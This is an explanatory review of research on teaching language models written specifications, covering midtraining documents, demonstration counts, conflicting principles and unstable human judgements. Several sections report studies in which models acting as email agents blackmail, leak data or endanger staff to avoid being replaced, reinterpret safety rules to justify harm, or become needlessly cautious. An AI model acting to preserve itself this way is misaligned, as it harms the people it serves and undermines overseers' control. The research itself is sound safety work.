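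The documents can be thought of as a prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with 90% of its weight on having no preferences, 8% on a taste in cheese alone, and 1% on each of the two values. The demonstrations rule out having no preferences, which raises affordability from 1% to 10%. Suppose also that the documents make affordability 20 times as plausible relative to the other explanations. The documents alone raise it to only 17%, because having no preferences is still the most likely explanation. The documents and demonstrations together raise it to 69%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models given only the documents generalised less well than models given both.

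In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models and tested for this combined effect directly. They measured how much the documents changed a model that was also trained on the cheese demonstrations, then subtracted how much the documents changed a model that wasn't. In the invented example, that is 59 points minus 16, or 43. Of the twelve differences, one for each of two values in each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model showed the strongest effect for the American value and none for affordability.

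After training on the pro-American documents, three of the models were more pro-American without the cheese demonstrations than with them. The documents may therefore have taught much of the value without the demonstrations. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so their result doesn't refute the original one, but it does suggest that the effect depends a good deal on the model.

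### The test on agents

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would do serious harm to avoid being replaced. The model works as a company's email agent and reads messages suggesting that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were single exchanges in a chat, so nothing in fine-tuning resembled this situation.

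The specification for this test explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist writing about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The table gives the average share of trials in which the model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
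|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Some demonstrations included written reasoning, meaning the steps the model took to reach its answer. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without this reasoning did better than demonstrations with the reasoning but no documents.

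Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results for Qwen2.5, with 47.9% for demonstrations alone and 3.3% with the documents added. For Qwen3 they measured 14.0% and 10.7%, so most of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

### How many demonstrations the documents replace

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Models trained on the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. On Qwen2.5, they reached rates of harmful behaviour similar to those of models trained without the documents, using about 40 times fewer demonstrations. On Qwen3, they used about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations left out written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they included it.

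These factors are rough. The largest number of demonstrations is only 64 times the smallest, so a 60-fold saving has to come from comparing the two ends of the range. Li and colleagues also trained only one model at each point on the curves. On Qwen3, demonstrations with written reasoning caught up at the largest dataset sizes, where both methods brought harmful behaviour close to zero. The documents may add little once a developer has plenty of such demonstrations, although a harder test might still reveal a difference.

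Models wrote the demonstrations, so cutting them from 80,000 to 2,000 saves training examples but not human judgements. The main human contribution is the specification, which the developer needs with or without the documents.

The documents are training data too. Their 41 million tokens, spread over 78,000 demonstrations, come to about 530 tokens each, or roughly 400 words. Using the documents reduces the total amount of training text if the average demonstration is longer than that, and increases it if the average is shorter. On Qwen3, where the documents cut the number of demonstrations needed tenfold, from 12,500 to 1,250, the total falls only if demonstrations average more than about 3,600 tokens.

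The documents could increase human work if people had to check everything. Checking 78,000 demonstrations at 30 seconds each would take 650 hours, while reading the documents' 41 million tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 2,000 hours. A developer would presumably check samples of both, but a mistake repeated throughout the documents could affect everything the model later learns from the demonstrations.

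### Rules that no demonstration covers

The most useful reduction would be to leave some rules out of the demonstrations entirely, since nobody can demonstrate every situation. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. A charter determines who gets each run based on qualifications and how much work each crew has already had, and it never mentions price. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the demonstrations used only five.

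The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the two clauses without demonstrations, the documents increased how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter from 19% to 53%, and how often Gemma 3 27B did from 26% to 37%. The documents therefore replaced some of the missing demonstrations, but not enough for a developer to rely on them.

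Even this gain came partly from demonstrations, because many of the documents described dispatchers applying a clause to a particular case. When Baines and colleagues replaced such cases for the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank on both models. Such documents are therefore partly advice and partly examples, like the cases a helpful teacher picks.

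Demonstrating some rules can also make a model follow others less often. In a second setting, the documents described a fictional programming language, "Python 4", and the demonstrations used four of its eight unusual rules. Before the demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four in 75% of the problems that called for them. After 1,024 training examples, it did so in 50%. For two smaller models, the rate fell from 60% to 24% and from 48% to 9%.

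### Reasons or more rules

Explanations make a specification longer, so they might help just by giving the model more to learn from. Li and colleagues controlled for this with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added reasons for them, and the third added more detailed subrules instead of reasons until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data with each.

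Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in the email test. Reasons did more to prevent what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving the reason for a rule can exclude interpretations that nobody thought to list. Suppose the firm tells its assistant never to promise a delivery date. The assistant might still write that a lost parcel "will certainly turn up this week", since that isn't quite a delivery date. The firm could add a subrule forbidding this phrase. Explaining that the courier controls the parcels and the firm can't keep such promises rules out the phrase and many similar ones.

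This comparison doesn't show how many fewer examples a model needs when it is taught the reasons. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations to measure the effect of having documents at all, but kept the amount of data the same when they compared reasons with rules. To measure the reduction, researchers would have to vary the number of demonstrations for each specification and compare how many the model needs to reach the same rate.

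Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations worked much better when they included reasons. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines a chance to do something unethical. This lowered its rate of harmful behaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts still declined but also discussed its values and the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

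They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, a 28-fold reduction. Reasons can't explain the whole reduction, because the situations changed too, and a model had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

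A much simpler experiment shows why such comparisons need a control. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10% of those answers. When each training answer began by stating the policy of always boxing the final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But an irrelevant opening sentence, saying that the question came from a larger set of problems, also raised the figure from 10% to 62.5%, which De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects. Without irrelevant sentences as a control, the whole increase to 94.5% would have looked like the effect of the policy.

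A specification with reasons can also help without any documents about it. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) added a chapter on helpfulness to Li and colleagues' version with reasons. Qwen 3.6-27B used it to write 14,274 prompts about difficult choices, along with criteria for judging the answers. The model then answered the prompts with the specification in view, judged its own answers and trained on the best ones with the specification removed. Its rate of harmful behaviour in the email test fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Li and colleagues started from different models, so the results don't show which method is better. But a developer who wants to save human work can use the same specification in at least two ways.

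### Knowing the specification without acting on it

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the method in 2026 on a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of traits they wanted it to have, then generated blog posts, emails, forum threads and research papers about a world in which Gemini has those traits. They trained the model first on these documents and then on chats in which an assistant shows the same traits.

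They tested it in four situations unlike the training chats. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, pressed it to confirm delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make it act against a trait. The other two were the email test and a set of tasks that pressured the model to break rules to meet a target. Fine-tuning on the chats improved results in all four. Midtraining improved results in most of them, and often added to the gains from fine-tuning.

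The team worked full-time for many weeks before midtraining produced a positive result, and early models often lost much of their general ability. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained seemed to help, as did rewriting every document after a critical review, but the team didn't test these changes separately.

Their early models also learned to describe the intended traits before they learned to show them. When the team asked for important principles that a language model should follow, midtrained models named those traits far more often than models trained only on chats. But the midtrained models didn't reliably show the traits in conversations.

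Even accurate examples can teach the wrong behaviour if they cover too narrow a range of cases. The Google DeepMind team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but their data only included examples where asking was sensible. Those examples fitted "always ask" as well as the intended rule, and the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that documents work better if they also explain when a trait shouldn't apply and how to weigh it against others.

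Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and behaviour. Experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less in a version of the email test. Training on a large set of documents and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and so did a finished product, Claude Opus 4.5.

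The trading experiment shows that a model can explain and endorse a rule it rarely follows. Baines and colleagues gave models the documents about the charter, then demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team changed 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations so that the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew over the one the charter required, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

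This change is reasonable for a learner choosing between two explanations. "Follow the charter" contradicts 164 demonstrations and "pick the cheapest" contradicts none, so the examples now outweigh the prior from the documents. The change is still a problem for a developer whose data contains a few bad demonstrations that all err in the same direction. Checking whether the model can recite its specification wouldn't detect the change.

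### What later training does to the lesson

Baines and colleagues also added bad demonstrations to the original email experiment. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the specification, harmful behaviour on Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% in models that had seen the documents and reached 65% in models that hadn't. The documents kept the rate lower at every share of bad demonstrations tested, but at 20%, the models that had seen them were back to 67%, their rate before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were bad.

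One argument for midtraining is that its effects should last longer than those of fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more durable. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this argument on the models that Li and colleagues had released. They found that further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material could erase the good behaviour without reducing the model's abilities, but the behaviour survived better in models that had been trained on the documents.

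They also found that the original training lowered the models' general abilities, which Li and colleagues hadn't reported measuring. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which Claude wrote in a style unlike Qwen's. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests recovered most of the loss on a test of difficult science questions and kept harmful behaviour low. These extra examples reduce the saving in training data, though they need no human labels.

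Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits last through reinforcement learning, which developers often use after fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a model trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs did better on questions close to those documents. But after training on mathematics and coding, it did no better on average in tests of agents than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in general and not the model's own specification, and its later training included nothing about safety, whereas Kutasov and colleagues used later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

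## What happens when principles are vague or conflict?

Advice can be true and still not settle a case. Suppose the firm sells electric heaters, and the staff member's page contains only two principles, "be helpful" and "avoid harm". She means both of them. One customer asks how to change a blown fuse, and another asks how to switch off the safety cut-out on a heater that keeps stopping. At least three rules are compatible with the page:

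| What she means | Explain how to change the fuse? | Explain how to switch off the cut-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk of injury is harm, and avoiding harm comes first | No | No |
| Only a serious risk is harm, and avoiding harm comes first | Yes | No |
| Being helpful comes first | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the list that left out the reference number, this page allows for the true preference, so the learner can still find it with enough judgements. But the learner has to use those judgements to work out both what each word covers and which principle takes priority when two conflict.

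A single judgement often can't show both which principle she puts first and what she counts as harm. If she approves the instructions for the cut-out, she may put helpfulness first, or she may put avoiding harm first but count only injuries to other people as harm. To tell these apart, the learner needs a case that everyone agrees involves harm, such as a customer asking how to make a heater catch fire in a neighbour's flat. Hardly anyone would approve a full answer, so few people can be putting helpfulness first in every case.

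A language model that labels replies using a page of principles may settle on one reading of an unclear word and apply it to thousands of replies. If that isn't the intended reading, the labels will be systematically wrong, and the vague page will be as harmful as a false one.

### How many judgements does a priority order take?

Suppose a page lists ten clear principles but doesn't give their order of priority. If the principles are strictly ranked, the better of two replies is the one favoured by the highest-ranked principle that distinguishes them. Ten principles have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Identifying the right one takes 21.8 bits of information, so the learner needs at least 22 yes/no judgements.

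To compare two principles, the learner shows her two replies that differ only on those two. Testing every pair would take 45 questions, but many answers follow from earlier ones. If honesty outranks politeness and politeness outranks brevity, the learner doesn't need to ask about honesty and brevity. A learner that inserts the principles into the order one at a time, halving the possible positions with each question, needs at most 25 questions. Merge insertion, a more elaborate sorting method, needs exactly 22. On random cases, the noise-free formula from the first section gives 363.

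Learning a strict order of the ten principles takes only 22 judgements, or 11 minutes. But a strict order is a crude way to describe a preference, because a reply that slightly breaks the top principle ranks below one that badly breaks the other nine.

If the principles have weights instead, several minor ones can together outweigh a major one. Three principles can be put in six strict orders. With weights, each order splits into two cases, depending on whether the lower two principles together outweigh the top one, for twelve cases in all. Ten principles can form opposing sides in 28,501 ways, and only 45 of these have a single principle on each side. A strict order settles all 28,501 conflicts, but knowing only the order of the weights leaves many of them unresolved.

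The weights have to be actual numbers if it also matters how helpful or harmful a reply is. With the bisection method of Ge and colleagues, learning ten weights to within a distance of 0.05 takes roughly 50 questions, and that number grows without limit as the required precision increases.

Exceptions also increase the number of questions needed. Suppose letters fall into 20 kinds, and one pair of principles swaps places in one kind. With 45 pairs, there are 45 × 20 = 900 possible exceptions, so finding the right one takes at least ten more questions. If each question can test only one pair in one kind of letter, the worst case is 899, because each question may rule out only one possibility, as in the search for a single forbidden reply.

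### Conflicts in a published specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that written principles don't settle. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which an assistant must trade one value against the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

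Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

The four companies train their models to different specifications, so these totals don't measure the vagueness of any one document. Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test on five OpenAI models, all trained to comply with OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and voted on whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each type.

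| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five models as a sign that the specification is faulty. If five quite different answers all break it, perhaps no answer could have satisfied it. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations. But they inferred the faults from the failures and didn't count them directly, and five models from one company may also fail together because of something in their training.

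In the bottom row, where the models gave strongly different answers to every request, the judges accepted all five answers 17.9% of the time, so the specification evidently gave no basis for choosing between them. Including the 5.1% on which all five failed, the text may not have settled 23% of these requests. On the other 77%, some answers passed and others failed, so the text did provide a basis for choosing, at least as the judges read it.

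The results depend heavily on how the judges interpreted the principles. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote. The figure would have been 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer. None of these rates applies to ordinary conversations, since the requests were written to create conflicts.

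### Can a list of principles reproduce people's judgements?

Researchers can also start from people's judgements and look for a list of principles that reproduces them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, define the problem as finding a short list with which a language model makes as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. For each judged pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice.
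2. The method groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the judged pairs and records which reply it favours, if either.
5. The method keeps the principles with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

The last step also discards principles that apply to fewer than one pair in ten. The first step can easily produce very narrow ones. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), which tries to improve the method, cites a principle that favours replies engaging with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce.

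Findeis and colleagues extracted lists of principles from 65 human comparisons and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o matched people's choices about as well with a list as when it was only asked to pick the better reply. It already shared most of these preferences, so the list could add little. They then reversed every human choice, so the list had to describe the opposite of what people usually prefer. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. When they extracted the lists from 324 comparisons instead, it matched 61%, so five times as many comparisons didn't produce a better list.

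GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, although it had the same lists as GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues note that a list may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model applying it room to interpret it.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examine how much that room matters. They point out that a list of principles isn't a decision rule, because it doesn't specify how to combine principles that conflict. They used six language models to extract lists from three sets of human preferences, then applied each list in several ways. They also tested refined lists, made by dropping weak principles early and rewriting middling ones after looking at cases where those principles had succeeded or failed. The table shows the average share of new human choices that each approach reproduced,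 where guessing would give 50%.

| How the principles are combined | Original lists | Refined lists |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each applicable principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original lists, the language model did nearly four points better than the vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it makes up for vague or missing principles with preferences of its own. If so, some of its accuracy doesn't come from the list. Refining the principles reduced its lead to less than a point, well within the margin of error.

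The language model and the vote often gave different answers from the same list. They agreed on 73.4% of pairs with the original lists and 78.4% with the refined ones. Clifford and colleagues recommend flagging cases where the answer depends on the method, so that people can inspect them or revise the principles.

The published averages support this. For the refined lists, they imply that when the two methods disagreed, the language model matched the human choice only about 52% of the time, so a human judgement on such a pair would be especially useful. But when the methods agreed, they were still wrong on about 31% of pairs, so agreement is weak evidence that the list is right.

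A strict order seems to describe these preferences slightly less well than a vote, though the margins overlap and the researchers had selected principles that worked well together in a vote. They also prove that a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, when d is odd. For 29 principles that is 16,384, while a tree for a strict order needs only 59. A document of "if this, then that" rules may therefore be a poor way to express a preference that balances many small considerations.

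### How much depends on the model that reads the list?

Two models may also apply the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same principles and pairs of replies. On average, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle was relevant. When both marked it as relevant, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which reply it favoured.

Some of this disagreement comes from models being inconsistent with themselves. When one model applied the same principle to the same pair of replies twice, it gave the same answer about which reply the principle favoured 80.5% of the time, while two different models agreed about 72% of the time. A firm can reduce a single model's inconsistency by asking it several times and taking the majority answer, but that won't remove differences in how models interpret the wording. Refining the principles raised agreement between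 models only slightly, to 73.0%.

A firm that switches to a new labelling model may therefore change its assistant's behaviour even if the wording of its principles stays the same. Before switching, it could have both models label the same replies and ask the staff member to judge some of the ones they label differently.

### Choosing and wording the principles

Some principles are vaguer or more redundant than others, so choosing them carefully may reduce the number of human judgements needed. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 185 principles from AI research, public consultation and psychology. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two replies in 1,800 conversations where the human choice was known. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time for the average principle, 62.5% for the best and 51.1% for the worst.

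On conversations about helpfulness, the best principle was to choose the response that provides the better answer, and it matched human choices 68.5% of the time. That principle contains almost no information about what people want, so the model must have relied on what it already knew. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the principle.

Principles that describe what a reply should do matched human choices more often than those that describe what it should avoid. The odds of a match were 27% higher, roughly equivalent to matching 61% of choices instead of 55%. Principles about actions did slightly better than principles about character traits. But Kyrychenko and colleagues mostly compared different principles rather than two wordings of the same one. The positive principles may have done better because of their subject, so rewriting "avoid harm" as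 "be safe" might not help.

They also shortened a list of 58 principles published by Anthropic. They recorded which replies each principle selected across 300 conversations and linked principles that tended to select the same ones. They removed duplicates, then kept the principles that consistently fell into the same group and had strong enough links to the rest. The method, which can work without human judgements, left 15 principles. They trained one model with the full list and another with the shortened one.

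| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to get round its safety training (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |

The shorter list did about as well or better, and neither list reduced the model's general knowledge or mathematical ability. Many of the principles seem to have been redundant, as in Constitutional AI, where the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness. Both models trained on the same 11,230 conversations, so the shorter list meant less text to write and read but no fewer training examples.

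Redundant principles can also distort a preference. Training drew principles at random from the list, without ranking them. If principles conflict, the labels will too, and the model will tend to follow the side with more principles behind it. Including three slightly different principles against giving medical advice effectively triples the weight of that warning.

Training on the principles also didn't make the models follow all of them. Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared the trained models' replies with the original model's, one principle at a time. It preferred the trained models' replies only about 46% of the time on average across the 58 principles. The trained models did best on a principle against aggression, at 63%, and worst on one about ethical sensitivity, at 21% to 23%. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than abstract aims.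 Conflict between principles may be another reason. A model that becomes more cautious can easily become less friendly, and the trained models also did badly on a principle about friendliness.

People who judge the same reply may also have different principles in mind. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract principles from written comments on replies and to record whether each reply satisfied them, as in "code readability: no". Up to three people had commented on each reply. Only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles resembled something that every other commenter on the same reply had mentioned. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a strict test of resemblance, so this result exaggerates the differences between commenters. Still, a page written by one staff member may leave out much of what her colleagues consider.

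### Do people hold the principles they endorse?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption made so far that principles and judgements are both evidence of a single preference. It draws on survey research, which has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. In a classic study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several issues were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

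Abstract principles seem especially vulnerable to this problem. Most people will agree that an AI system should respect autonomy, but few have considered what they would give up for it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people may give different support to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", although the researchers regard the two statements as logically equivalent. If so, a page of principles may record what sounds right to its author, while her marks record how she responds to actual replies. Collecting more marks would then show that they differ from her principles, but wouldn't show which to believe.

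Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether people's abstract endorsements of principles predict their choices. They propose testing this by forcing people to trade one principle against another.

People's judgements about specific cases are also unstable. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, including three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons within these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

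People may have had good reason to respond to the wording in the reactor pair, because the average ratings also differed (79.6 and 64.7). But in a pair about finding security flaws in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart even though the averages were almost equal.

Much of the instability occurs where little is at stake. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 instances in which one person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 26 involved small talk or plain facts, and only four involved contested values.

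Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the instability isn't purely random, because less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. But they count a rater as inconsistent if her ratings vary widely within a theme such as self-harm, and a careful rater's would too if she separated mild prompts from serious ones.

If the firm cannot completely trust either the page or the marks, it can revise each in light of the other, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The staff member applies her page to replies she has already marked and looks at every mismatch. Suppose she approved instructions for switching off the cut-out because the customer was a qualified electrician testing the heater. She may decide that the mark was right and add an exception to the page. If she accepted a reply that promised a delivery date because she found the reply charming, she may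 decide that the page was right and change the mark.

If the page and the marks disagree on 40 of 200 replies and she spends two minutes on each disagreement, the review takes 80 minutes. She can always make them agree by changing one or the other, so their agreement afterwards proves little. She still has to judge fresh replies without seeing the page's answers, as in the earlier check of a finished rule.

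She should also mark some replies a second time, weeks later, to estimate her error rate, because that check has to allow for her mistakes. If she agrees with her earlier marks 82% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she marks about one reply in ten wrongly. If the review has changed what she wants, some of her old marks no longer describe her preference, and the learner needs new ones.
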